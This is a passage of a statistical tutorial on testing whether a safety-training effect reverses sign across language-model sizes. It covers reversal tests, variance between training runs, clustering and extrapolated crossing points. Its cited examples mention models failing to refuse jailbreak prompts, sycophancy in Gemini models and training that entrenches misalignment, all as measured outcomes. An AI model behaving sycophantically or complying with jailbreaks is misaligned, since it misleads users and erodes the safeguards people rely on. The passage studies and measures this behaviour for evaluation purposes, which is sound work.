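In Pan and Wolfe's interval method (1997), researchers plot a confidence interval for the effect at each model size, widened to allow for the number of sizes. They find a reversal if one interval lies entirely on the beneficial side of zero and another entirely on the harmful side. For the invented data, the intervals are −9.9 to −2.1 at 1B, −5.9 to +1.9 at 7B and −2.9 to +8.9 at 70B. Only the 1B interval excludes zero, so the method does not detect a reversal.

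When the dividing line is zero, this is equivalent to the range test. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, describe it as a standard correction of the one-sided p-values for the number of groups. The p-values they report from the software are consistent with a correction for $K-1$ groups, as in the range test.

The more useful feature of the interval method is that the dividing line need not be zero. A developer who does not care about a harm of half a point can require the harmful interval to lie entirely above, say, +2 points. The R package by Yu, Suh and Pan runs this method and the Gail–Simon test.

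### Setting aside the sizes that clearly benefit

The tests described so far become stricter as researchers add model sizes, even if the training obviously helps at the added sizes. The Gail–Simon critical value allows for the possibility that the effect is zero at all sizes but one, in which case the training would look harmful by chance at about half of the zero-effect sizes. This precaution is excessive if most sizes show strong benefits.

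Zhao and colleagues avoid it with a conditional test. To test for harm, they calculate a one-sided p-value at each model size and discard those above a threshold, usually 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the sizes with harmful estimates. They divide the remaining p-values by the threshold (doubling them if it is 0.5), then combine them with a standard method that accounts for how many remain. They do the same for benefit, and the p-value for a reversal is the larger of the two results.

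Dividing the remaining p-values by the threshold corrects for having discarded the unpromising sizes. Without this correction, the test would produce too many false alarms. If the true effect at a size is exactly zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a p-value that is kept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the doubled value behaves like an ordinary p-value. If the true effect is a benefit, the doubled p-value for harm tends to be larger still, which makes false alarms rarer. Zhao and colleagues prove this for one-sided tests of normal estimates and several other common cases, but the estimates at different sizes must be independent.

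In their example, 2 of 100 groups have p-values of 0.001 and the other 98 have p-values close to 1. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of groups, which gives $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$. The conditional version doubles the 0.001 and multiplies the result by the number of groups that remain, which gives $0.002 \times 2 = 0.004$.

Whether this helps in a study of model sizes depends on how many sizes there are. If exactly one size shows harm and the evidence of benefit elsewhere is strong, the harmful estimate must be at least this many standard errors from zero:

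| Number of sizes | Gail–Simon | Range test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 2.23 | 1.96 |

The conditional test is a poor choice for two model sizes, because it doubles p-values to correct for a selection step that the simpler tests don't have. It is about as good as the range test for three sizes and better for four or more.

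Zhao and colleagues also compared the power of the tests by simulation, using 100 groups and effects measured in standard errors. The conditional test appears twice in their table of results because they combined its p-values in two ways, with Bonferroni and with Fisher's method. Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value, whereas Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of all of them, which lets many weak signals count together.

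| True effects | Gail–Simon | Pan–Wolfe | Conditional, Bonferroni | Conditional, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at +4, one at −4, the rest zero | 13% | 60% | 60% | 12% |
| One at +4, 99 at −1 | 0% | 52% | 45% | 20% |
| 20 at +1, 80 at −1 | 3% | 12% | 14% | 50% |
| 50 at +1, 50 at −1 | 94% | 20% | 19% | 97% |

The Gail–Simon test does well only when harms and benefits are evenly balanced. Methods that rely on the most extreme values are best for detecting a single large harm, and Fisher's version of the conditional test is best for detecting many small ones. The differences between these methods will be smaller with three or four model sizes than with 100 groups.

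Two other alternatives can produce many false reversals. Boos and colleagues found that the "pushback" test, also from the 1990s, detected a reversal in up to 31% of simulated trials that had none, instead of the intended 5%.

Bayman and colleagues developed a Bayesian test that starts from a prior belief that the effects in different groups are similar, then calculates how much the data raise the probability of a reversal. It often had more power than the Gail–Simon test when group sizes were unequal. But when the treatment worked in two of the seven hospitals and had no effect in the other five, the test detected a reversal up to 61% of the time. The prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero, so five effects close to zero will almost certainly seem to include some small harms. This is a serious weakness for a study of model sizes, where the most likely alternative to a reversal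 is a benefit that vanishes. The problem is smaller if the researchers look only for harms large enough to matter. In the aneurysm trial, the Bayesian analysis put the probability of any reversal between men and women at 64%, but the probability of a reversal with at least a 10-point effect in each direction was practically zero.

### Gail and Simon's breast-cancer data

The choice of test made a difference in the trial that Gail and Simon used as their example. It compared two drug combinations in 1,260 women with breast cancer, one with tamoxifen and one without. The outcome was the percentage of women alive and free of disease after three years, so a positive difference means that adding tamoxifen helped. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, reproduce the data for four groups, defined by age and by the level of progesterone receptor in the tumour:

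| Group | With tamoxifen | Without | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, low receptor | 59.9% | 43.6% | +16.3 | 7.9 |
| 50 or over, low receptor | 52.6% | 63.9% | −11.3 | 6.9 |
| Under 50, high receptor | 65.1% | 69.8% | −4.7 | 6.1 |
| 50 or over, high receptor | 63.9% | 79.0% | −15.1 | 5.5 |

Tamoxifen seemed to help the first group and harm the other three. The only positive estimate is 2.07 standard errors from zero, so the positive sum is 2.07² = 4.28. The negative sum is 10.9. The smaller sum is below 5.43, the critical value for four groups, so the reversal is not significant under the Gail–Simon test (p = 0.0877).

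The conditional test gives p = 0.0403, the larger of the results for the two directions. Only the first group has a positive estimate, so its one-sided p-value of 0.020 is doubled to 0.040 but needs no further correction. The three p-values on the negative side combine to give 0.020. The conditional test takes the observed signs as given. The Gail–Simon test gives a larger p-value because it allows for the possibility that the true effect was zero in two of the three groups that did worse with tamoxifen, in which case either of them might also have shown a benefit by chance.

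Heller and Solari also transformed the percentages to stabilize their standard errors, but this explains little of the lower p-value. The Gail–Simon formula gives about 0.09 on the transformed data too.

Changing the outcome measure matters more. Boos and colleagues list results for the same four groups as log relative hazards, which compare how quickly patients relapsed or died over the whole follow-up, not just whether they had done so by three years. The first group's effect is then 2.55 standard errors from zero, and the Gail–Simon formula gives p = 0.03. Because the same trial can give p-values from 0.03 to 0.09, a result of 0.04 is persuasive only if the researchers chose the test and the measure before seeing the data. It is fair to call the evidence from this trial suggestive.

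### Finding out which sizes benefit and which are harmed

A significant reversal test shows that both signs occur, but it identifies which size benefits and which is harmed only when there are just two sizes. SAS reports two additional p-values, one for evidence that at least one effect is positive and one for evidence that at least one is negative. In the invented three-size data, these are about 0.005 for a benefit at some size and 0.45 for a harm at some size, so the data support a benefit but provide little evidence of the harm needed for a reversal.

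Heller and Solari use closed testing to draw conclusions about individual sizes. For each size, they test the hypothesis that the effect is zero or has the opposite sign to the estimate. If the 1B estimate is a benefit, for example, the hypothesis is that the 1B effect is zero or a harm. They then test every combination of these hypotheses, and draw a conclusion about a size only if they can reject every combination that includes that size's hypothesis. This keeps the chance of even one wrong sign at or below 5%. For the invented data, the method confirms a benefit at 1B and leaves the signs at 7B and 70B undecided.

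In the breast-cancer trial, basic closed testing confirms only that tamoxifen harmed the older women with high receptor levels. Heller and Solari require a significant conditional test for a reversal before any other conclusion. This lets them also conclude, at the 5% level, that tamoxifen helped the younger women with low receptor levels, while the other two groups remain undecided. But if the reversal test fails, their version allows no conclusions. At the 3% level it allows none, whereas the basic version still confirms the harm. The basic version is the better choice for a team mainly interested in whether its method works at each size, and a team whose main claim is a reversal can use Heller and Solari's.

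### Correlated estimates and few runs

Estimates at different sizes may share some errors. If researchers use the same test questions at 7B and 70B, an unusually easy set could make the training look better at both. The errors are then positively correlated, which makes a false reversal between the two sizes less likely.

Negative correlation between the two estimates, unlike positive correlation, can push the test's false positive rate above 5%. In the extreme case, the correlation is −1 and there is no true effect at either size. The two standardised estimates are then equal in size and opposite in sign, so both exceed 1.64 in absolute value whenever one does, which happens 10% of the time. Bringing the rate back to 5% requires a cutoff of 1.96. This could happen to researchers who subtract the average effect from each of two equally precise estimates before testing their signs, because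 the adjusted estimates will always be equal and opposite, whatever the training does.

In 1993, Russek-Cohen and Simon worked out the cutoffs for two correlated estimates, and Miller and colleagues later arrived at the same test independently. At the 5% level, the cutoff is 1.64 for any correlation above about −0.75 and rises towards 1.96 for correlations below that. Most comparisons of two model sizes therefore need no correction for correlation.

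With three or more sizes, even positive correlation can make the Gail–Simon test produce too many false positives. Suppose the training has a large benefit at 1B and no effect at 7B or 70B, and that the errors at 7B and 70B are almost perfectly correlated. When one of these two estimates shows harm by chance, so does the other, and the test counts the same error twice. Its false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 7%. The range test counts only the larger of the two harmful estimates, so its rate falls to about 2.5%, which makes it the safer choice when all the sizes share test questions. Miller and colleagues point to a procedure by Kim (2023) that handles any number of estimates and any pattern of correlation.

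The cutoffs also assume that the standard errors are known. Researchers with only a few runs have to estimate them, and some estimates will be too small by chance. Bayman and colleagues note that Silvapulle derived exact critical values for small samples in 2001. With two sizes, researchers can correct for this by replacing 1.64 with the cutoff from a t-distribution. For three trained and three untrained models at each size, with similar variation in both groups, that cutoff is 2.13. Using 1.64 would raise the maximum false-positive rate from 5% to about 9%.

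These corrections don't help if the test compares the wrong groups. Zhao and colleagues analysed studies from 11 districts of a school calendar with shorter, more frequent holidays. When they treated each school as a separate group, the Gail–Simon test found a reversal (p = 0.011), so the calendar apparently helped in some schools and did harm in others. When they treated each district as a group, the test did not find one (p = 0.35). A claim about model size is like the claim about districts, because each size includes many models. If training helps one 7B model and harms one 70B model, the effect may differ between those two models without differing between 7B and 70B models in general.

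## What counts as an independent observation

A claim that a safety method harms 70B models is about what would happen if someone used the method on such a model again. Ten thousand responses from one trained model show precisely how that model behaves, but researchers have to repeat the training to learn how much the effect varies between training runs. If they instead treat the responses as independent tests of the method, their standard errors will be too small and they will find too many reversals.

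*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most research on BERT, an early Google language model, relied on a few released copies, so the team trained 25 new ones with different random choices to find out which results were due to the procedure.

Fine-tuning can also give different results when only the seed changes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a 1B Llama model several times with the same data and settings, and its harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning always made the model more harmful, so the direction of the effect was clear, but the seed could easily have changed which of two similar methods looked more harmful.

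*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports an apparent improvement that did not recur when the team retrained the model with new seeds. With one seed, a 7B model seemed to improve steadily as the team added training examples, and the confidence interval for one of these improvements excluded zero. When the team repeated the training with three new seeds, the average scores for all four amounts of data were almost identical (0.0397 to 0.0407), and going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples helped with some seeds but not others. The original interval accounted for the choice of test questions but not for the choice of seed.

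Researchers often know about this problem but lack the resources to fix it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning data with one seed each, and warns that its error bars do not include the full variation between runs. *SHARD* (2026) uses five sets of responses drawn from the same trained models because retraining every model was not possible, and notes that this is no substitute for retraining.

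### Four sources of chance variation

Suppose researchers want the average rate of unwanted behaviour after safety training. They take $B$ base models of one size and train each with $S$ seeds. Every resulting model then answers the same $Q$ prompts (test messages) $R$ times. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average, which is its squared standard error, is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{BS} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{BSQR}.$$

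Here $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation between base models, $\sigma_S$ between safety-training seeds, $\sigma_Q$ between prompts, and $\sigma_R$ between responses to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks only the last two terms, because the others don't contain $Q$. Adding responses to each prompt shrinks only the last term.

The formula doesn't account for different models failing on different prompts. This adds a term that shrinks as the number of base models or prompts grows.

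*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a similar formula for other parts of an evaluation, such as the wording of prompts. In its simulations, an interval that omits a source of variation misses the true value more often as the number of questions grows, because the interval narrows while the omitted error stays the same size.

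### How much identically trained models differ

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured several of these terms in 150 safety-trained models with 1B parameters. They started with 25 data recipes, each a different selection of pretraining text. Each recipe had three base models that differed in their pretraining seed, and every base model received the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get harmful answers, and measured how often the model failed to refuse.

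The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. The last two are random differences between training runs, and together they made up about half the variance. The 95% intervals are wide (12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%, respectively), so the study does not establish that the choice of base model matters more than the safety-training seed. The shares also depend on how refusals are identified, and the recipe's share fell to 23% when Chang and colleagues used a different automatic judge.

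The standard deviation of the failure rate was 2.7 percentage points between base models and 2.1 between safety-training seeds. Sampling of responses contributed only 0.15 points, because each model gave about 64,000 responses. One model's failure rate was therefore an estimate of its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, even though the model's rate on those prompts was known almost exactly. The standard deviation between recipes was about the same, at 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order to the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

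The table below applies the four-term formula to these results, with one response per prompt. The prompt and response columns are rough calculations from the study's published averages for 1B models. All figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| Design | Base model | Safety-training seed | Prompts | Responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 100 prompts | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
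| 1 model, 1,000 prompts | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 model, 10,000 prompts | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 3 base models with 1 seed each, 1,000 prompts | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Adding two base models cuts the standard error by more than a third, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts barely reduces it. Adding safety-training seeds on the same base model helps less than adding base models. In Chang and colleagues' estimates, which treat the prompts as fixed, the standard error is 2.93 points with four seeds on one base model and 2.43 points with one seed on each of two base models. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 12 base models.

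The study had no untrained comparison group, so these figures describe the failure rate after safety training, not the effect of the training. If control models varied just as much, an effect estimated from one trained model and one unrelated control would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 3.44 \approx 4.9$ points.

### Six Gemini models and 6,490 responses

*The Granularity Gap*, an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, illustrates the problem with counting responses rather than models as independent observations. Between generations 2.5 and 3.0, the gap between the Pro and Flash classes went from +0.23 to −0.06 points on a five-point scale. The test for an interaction between generation and class gave F = 18.29 with 1 and 6,486 degrees of freedom (p = 0.00002). The 6,486 is the number of responses, 6,490, minus four, one for each average that the test compares.

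Those responses came from only six models. Two classes in two generations make four cells, with just one or two models in each. The number of responses implies that the test also included Flash-Lite, a smaller 2.5 model that the 0.23-point comparison leaves out.

The p-value accounts for chance variation in these six models' responses, but it assumes that every response is independent. The responses aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 350 prompts, many of them under three different sets of instructions. The audit acknowledges this and estimates that all 8,830 of its responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Dividing F by the ratio of these two numbers, 5.15, gives 3.6, or p = 0.06. This correction is probably too strong for a comparison between models, because a difficult prompt raises all their scores and much of its effect cancels out.

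Neither version allows for differences between training runs. A rough way to account for them is to reduce each model to its average score. Flash-Lite's average is about 1.84, calculated from the published figures, so the gap between classes changes by about 0.24 points. Only the two cells with two models each show how much models of the same kind differ. They give the change a standard error of about 0.13 with two degrees of freedom, so p is roughly 0.2. Both the standard error and p are probably too low, because two variants of one product are likely to be more alike than two independently trained models.

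The audit is therefore good evidence that these particular models differ, which helps someone choosing between them, but weak evidence that Google's training changed how sycophancy varies with size from one generation to the next.

### Pairing trained and control models

Researchers can remove some of the variation between base models by using the same ones in both arms of an experiment. They give one copy of each base model the safety training and another copy the control training, then take the difference between the two results.

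Suppose base model $b$ has an unusual tendency $u_b$ towards the unwanted behaviour, and also responds to the safety training by $v_b$ more or less than the average base model. The control copy's rate includes $u_b$, and the trained copy's rate includes $u_b + v_b$. Subtracting removes $u_b$ but leaves $v_b$. If each copy gets $S$ runs with independent seeds, and seeds matter equally in both arms, the variance of the estimated effect is

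$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{B} + \frac{2\sigma_S^2}{BS} + \text{terms for prompts and responses}.$$

Sellam and colleagues show how much pairing can help. They measured gender bias in BERT as the correlation between its pronoun choices for 60 occupations and the share of women in those jobs. Across the 25 base models, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. After further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, it ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. The ranges overlap, so comparing one trained model with an unrelated control could have suggested that bias rose or that it fell. Comparing each model with its own base showed that the bias fell in most of them, by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001).

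With the standard deviations from Chang and colleagues, perfect pairing would reduce the standard error of an effect from about 4.9 points to 3.0 for one trained model and one control. The actual gain would be smaller if base models respond differently to the training, as some of Chang and colleagues' other results suggest. The group correlated the failure rates of pairs of models, prompt by prompt. With the same safety data, the correlation was 0.985 for models that shared a base model and 0.814 for those that did not. When the safety data differed, sharing a base model raised the correlation by much less, from 0.470 to 0.558.

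For a paired comparison, both arms need to start from the same finished base model, because sharing a pretraining seed is not enough. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more with its original seed. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the correlation for different seeds than to the correlation for a shared base model. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations are enough to make two runs with the same seed diverge.

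Pairing also cannot show how much the effect varies between base models if there is only one at a given size. A team might train ten pairs from the same 70B base model and estimate the effect very precisely, but all ten would share the same $v_b$. The result would apply to that base model rather than to 70B models in general. Base models from other developers would help, although they differ in more than their random choices.

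### Shared prompts

The same logic applies to prompts. If both arms answer the same ones, a prompt that is difficult for every model cancels when researchers subtract. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the individual prompts. When the two standard errors are equal and $\rho$ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. In an example by Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, two models answer a coding test of 164 questions and each gets about half of them right. The standard error of the difference is 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. Averaging many responses to each question as well reduces it to 1 or 2 points. But all these standard errors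 describe two particular models, so they are still too small for a claim about a training method.

Using the same prompts at every size also leaves the estimated effects positively correlated. Prompt difficulty cancels within each size, but the training may still work better on some prompts than others. With a standard error of 4 points at each size and a correlation of 0.3, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 4.7 points instead of 5.7. Shared prompts therefore make it easier to detect a change in the effect, but they do not make the estimate at either size more precise.

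### Clustering and resampling by training run

Suppose a team trains three 7B models and collects 1,000 responses from each, and the models behave badly 12%, 18% and 24% of the time, for an average of 18%. If all 3,000 responses were independent, the standard error of that average would be $\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82 / 3000}$, or 0.7 points. But the three rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the standard error is $6/\sqrt{3} = 3.5$ points, five times as large. With only three runs, the 95% interval also extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96, from about 3% to 33%.

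A clustered standard error makes a similar correction in more complicated analyses. It allows errors to be correlated within a group and assumes independence only between groups. Evan Miller applies it to related test questions, such as several about one passage. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

The right cluster depends on what the researchers want to generalise to. Clustering by passage or prompt accounts for how the result might vary with a different selection of questions, but a claim about a training method also requires clustering by training run. If several runs share a base model and the claim is about base models in general, the cluster is the base model.

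Researchers can also resample whole runs, as in Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap. They draw base models at random with replacement, keeping each model's responses together, and separately draw test examples with replacement. They calculate the result from that combination and repeat the process many times to see how much the result varies. In a paired experiment, they use the same drawn base models in both arms. If a base model has several fine-tuning runs, they average those runs' results before resampling.

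Leaving out either source of variation can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared the BERT models given further training on text with swapped pronouns to others pretrained on such text. The second group seemed less biased, by 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

Resampling does not work well with very few runs. On average, it understates the variance between runs by a third with three runs and by half with two. With one run, every draw is the same, so the estimated variance is zero.

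### One run at the largest size

Researchers often do only one training run on the largest models because of the compute required. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for example, used five seeds for its smaller models but one seed at 70B. Repeating the pretraining takes even more compute and is rare, but *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) pretrained ten 7B models that differed only in their initial weights. Chang and colleagues put the compute at about 15,000 processor-hours per run.

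Economists have the same problem when they study a law that only one state has passed. *Assessing Inference Methods* (2019) shows that the usual clustered formula then estimates the variance for that state as exactly zero, because the formula measures how far each treated state is from the treated average, and a single state equals its own average. The software still reports a standard error, but one that reflects only the other states. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) advises against reporting clustered standard errors in this situation. The problem often fades quickly as the number of treated groups grows, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), but having very few control groups is just as bad.

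A single 70B run can't show how much results vary between runs at that size, so researchers have to estimate this variance from smaller models. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (Lau and Li, 2025) provides a valid test for one treated group, but it requires researchers to state in advance how much more variable that group could be than the control groups. For model size, they would have to assume a limit on how much more results vary between runs at 70B than at 7B.

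There is little evidence that this variation is the same at every size. Chang and colleagues also tested twelve models at each of three sizes, all from one data recipe. The gap between the highest and lowest failure rates was 5.9 points at 150M parameters, 14.0 at 300M and 5.7 at 1B.

Variation between runs can also go unseen in small models but appear in larger ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from different seeds can form separate clusters, and that the distribution changes with model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of the same size that either solve a task reliably or fail completely, with success more likely in larger models. Suppose an unwanted behaviour similarly appears in 5% of small-model runs and 50% of large-model runs. The standard deviation between runs would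 then be 2.3 times as large in the large models. Five small-model runs would also have a 77% chance of all looking alike, which would suggest that runs do not vary.

Researchers who borrow a variance can at least report how wrong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Suppose five trained and five control runs at 7B have a standard deviation of 2.5 points within each group, while one trained and one control run at 70B give an estimated harm of 8 points. If runs vary equally at both sizes, the 70B estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.5 = 3.5$ points. The estimate is then 2.3 standard errors from zero, above the one-sided cutoff of 1.86 for a standard deviation estimated from ten runs in two groups. But if the standard deviation at 70B is more than about 1.2 times the one at 7B, the harm is no longer significant.

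## Estimating how the effect varies with model size

The tests for a change of sign do not use the order of the model sizes. Researchers can use that order by fitting the effect as a function of size. This gives them more power to detect a steady change and lets them estimate the model size at which the effect crosses zero, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the function.

### A trend line and its crossing point

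The simplest model is a straight line on a logarithmic scale,

$$\Delta(N) = a + b \log_{10} N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The effect at 1B is then $a$, and $b$ is the change in the effect each time the model becomes ten times larger. If $b$ is not zero, the line crosses zero at $\log_{10} N = -a/b$, which is the crossing point.

The invented data from the reversal tests had effects of −6, −2 and +3 points at 1B, 7B and 70B, with standard errors of 2, 2 and 3. On the log scale, the sizes are $x = 0$, 0.845 and 1.845. Each estimate gets a weight of $w = 1/\text{SE}^2$, so that noisy estimates pull less on the line. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.11, which add up to $W = 0.611$. The fit then takes four steps:

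1. The weighted averages are $\bar{x} = 0.681$ for size and $\bar{d} = -2.73$ for the effect.
2. The weighted spread of the sizes is $S = \sum w(x - \bar{x})^2 = 0.273$.
3. The slope is $b = \sum w(x-\bar{x})(d-\bar{d})/S = 1.328/0.273 = 4.86$, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{S} = 1.91$.
4. The intercept is $a = \bar{d} - b\bar{x} = -6.04$.

The effect therefore worsens by about 4.9 points with each tenfold increase in size. The slope is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.01), which is stronger evidence than the heterogeneity test gave on the same data (p = 0.04). The slope test is more sensitive here because it tests only for a linear trend, and these estimates happen to lie almost exactly on a line. The fitted line crosses zero at $6.04/4.86 = 1.24$ on the log scale, or about 17B.

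A benefit that shrinks as models get larger, without ever becoming a harm, can produce a significant slope, so the slope by itself doesn't show that the method helps models below 17B and harms larger ones.

### How uncertain the crossing point is

The crossing point is a ratio of two noisy estimates, and ratios behave badly when the denominator could be close to zero. If the true slope were nearly flat, a tiny change in it would move the crossing point by orders of magnitude. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method that the statistician Edgar Fieller published in 1940. Applied to a trend line, it keeps every size at which the fitted effect is not significantly different from zero:

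$$(a + bx)^2 \le 1.96^2 \left[\frac{1}{W} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{S}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the line's height at $x$, multiplied by $1.96^2$ for a 95% interval. Writing $u$ for $x - \bar{x}$ and putting in the numbers gives

$$(-2.73 + 4.86u)^2 \le 3.84\,(1.64 + 3.66u^2),$$

which simplifies to $9.56u^2 - 26.51u + 1.15 \le 0$. This holds for $u$ between 0.044 and 2.73, so $x$ lies between 0.725 and 3.41. In parameters, the 95% interval for the crossing point runs from about 5B to 2.6 trillion.

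The upper end is far beyond the largest model tested, so the data do not show harm anywhere in the tested range. The fitted effect at 70B leads to the same conclusion. It is +2.9 with a standard error of 2.6, and the one-sided p-value for harm is 0.13. A straight line can cross zero only once and the benefit at 1B is clear, so this is also the p-value for a reversal between 1B and 70B. It is smaller than the Gail–Simon p-value of 0.31, but using it requires accepting the straight-line model.

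A common shortcut, the Taylor or delta method, treats the ratio as approximately normal. Here it gives an interval of about 4B to 82B, which makes the estimate of the crossing look far more precise than it is. Franz found that this approximation works well when the denominator is many standard errors from zero, but the slope here is only 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is too close.

Fieller's interval is finite only when the slope is significant at the matching level. The slope in the invented data is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so the 99% interval is unbounded. It includes every size above 3.6B, as well as some meaningless sizes far below one parameter. Franz calls unbounded intervals "discomforting" but correct, and cites proofs that any method which never produces them can be wrong much more often than its stated error rate. Reporting a crossing point only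 when its interval is finite causes a similar problem, because the reported 95% intervals can then miss the true value far more than 5% of the time.

The crossing point also depends on the scale used for model size. A straight line fitted to the same three effects crosses zero at 17B parameters on a logarithmic scale and at 40B on a linear one. The data cannot rule out the linear-scale fit (p = 0.24 for lack of fit). Other measures of size would also move the crossing. Canale points out that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, can have ten or more times as many total parameters as active ones.

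### Crossing points beyond the tested range

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) shows that the point where a fitted line reaches zero can mean very little when it lies beyond the last data point. Gumaan studied AI agents that call software tools. When a call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the failed call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured whether this record makes the model less likely to write the same call again.

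The outcome is the "corrective gain", the log-probability of the failed call before the record minus its log-probability afterwards. A negative gain is a harm, because the model has become more likely to repeat the mistake. The gain was negative for all six chat models tested, which had 135M to 1.7B parameters. It averaged −17.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) in a simulated office, or about −1 per token of the call. In a comparison with a neutral message, copying the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect.

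The harm was smaller in larger models. A line fitted to the effect against log model size rises by 9.51 nats per tenfold increase in size and reaches zero at 37.6B parameters, 22 times the size of the largest model tested. When Gumaan left out one model at a time, the estimated crossing ranged from 20B to 79B. Gumaan reports the 37.6B figure "in order to argue against it" and declines to name a crossing point.

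The true uncertainty is wider than the range from 20B to 79B. With six models, the published fit ($R^2 = 0.64$) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 for the slope, so Fieller's 95% interval has no upper limit. Calculated from the six published averages, the interval includes every size above about 4B, and even that assumes the linear trend continues. The models also come from four families with different training data, and two models of similar size can differ by several nats. Gumaan attributes the trend to larger models copying less, not to their understanding error messages better. At 8B or 70B, copying might keep declining at the same rate, or understanding might start to matter more, and we can't tell which from the small models.

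The same caution applies to safety training. A benefit that shrinks between 1B and 7B parameters may fall to zero and then become a harm in larger models, or it may level off.

### Effects that do not follow a line

Fitting a straight line can create a false reversal even inside the tested range. Suppose the true effect is −12 at 1B and loses three quarters of its size with each tenfold increase in model size, so that it is −3 at 10B and −0.75 at 100B. The intervention then helps at every size. With equal weights, the best straight line through these three points crosses zero at 86B, gives an effect of +0.4 at 100B and predicts a harm of 6 points at one trillion. More data would not help, because the example has no noise. *Interacting With Curves* warns psychologists that linear models of interactions can reliably produce effects of the wrong sign when the true relationship is curved.

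A line also fails for an intervention that works best at a middle size, because the fitted slope may be close to zero. Adding a squared term lets the curve bend once, but with three sizes the curve passes through every point exactly, so no data are left to check the fit.

Clinical statisticians have an alternative that assumes no particular curve, the subpopulation treatment effect pattern plot (STEPP). They sort patients by a continuous characteristic such as age, then estimate the treatment effect in overlapping windows. An example in *A critical review of graphics for subgroup analyses in clinical trials* uses windows of about 40 patients, each sharing about 30 with its neighbour. The statisticians plot the effect in each window against the average age there, with a confidence band wide enough to cover all the windows at once. If the overall effect falls outside the band somewhere, the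 effect probably varies with age.

*A Novel Approach to Assess the Predictiveness of a Continuous Biomarker* describes a corresponding test. The test takes the largest distance, in standard errors, between any window's effect and the overall effect, and compares it with the largest distances found in random rearrangements of the data. It tests whether the effect varies with size at all, not whether it changes sign. To support a reversal, the confidence band would have to lie entirely below zero at some sizes and entirely above zero at others.

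For language models, the units in the windows should be trained models, or pairs of trained and control models. A team with 12 model sizes could use windows of four sizes that share three with the next window, which gives nine windows. Much of the resulting curve's smoothness will come from the overlap, because neighbouring windows have three quarters of their data in common and at most three of the nine windows can have no sizes in common. Wide windows can also hide a local harm. If there is a harmful effect of +8 at one size and an effect of −4 at each of the three sizes around it, the window's average is −1. Narrow windows avoid this but are noisier, and *Investigating treatment-effect modification by a continuous covariate in IPD meta-analysis* lists the dependence on window size among the method's main weaknesses. With three or four sizes, there are too few for sliding windows, and a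 plot of the separate estimates is just as informative.

### What small models predict about large ones

Canale's study of Qwen2.5 models is a rare test of how well a trend holds across a wide range of model sizes, with seven from 0.5B to 72B. Canale preregistered the study, making the analysis plan public before the main runs began. It measures the alignment burden (the effort needed to reach a safety target) rather than the effect of a fixed amount of training, so it cannot show a sign reversal. But it involves the same problem of extrapolating from small models.

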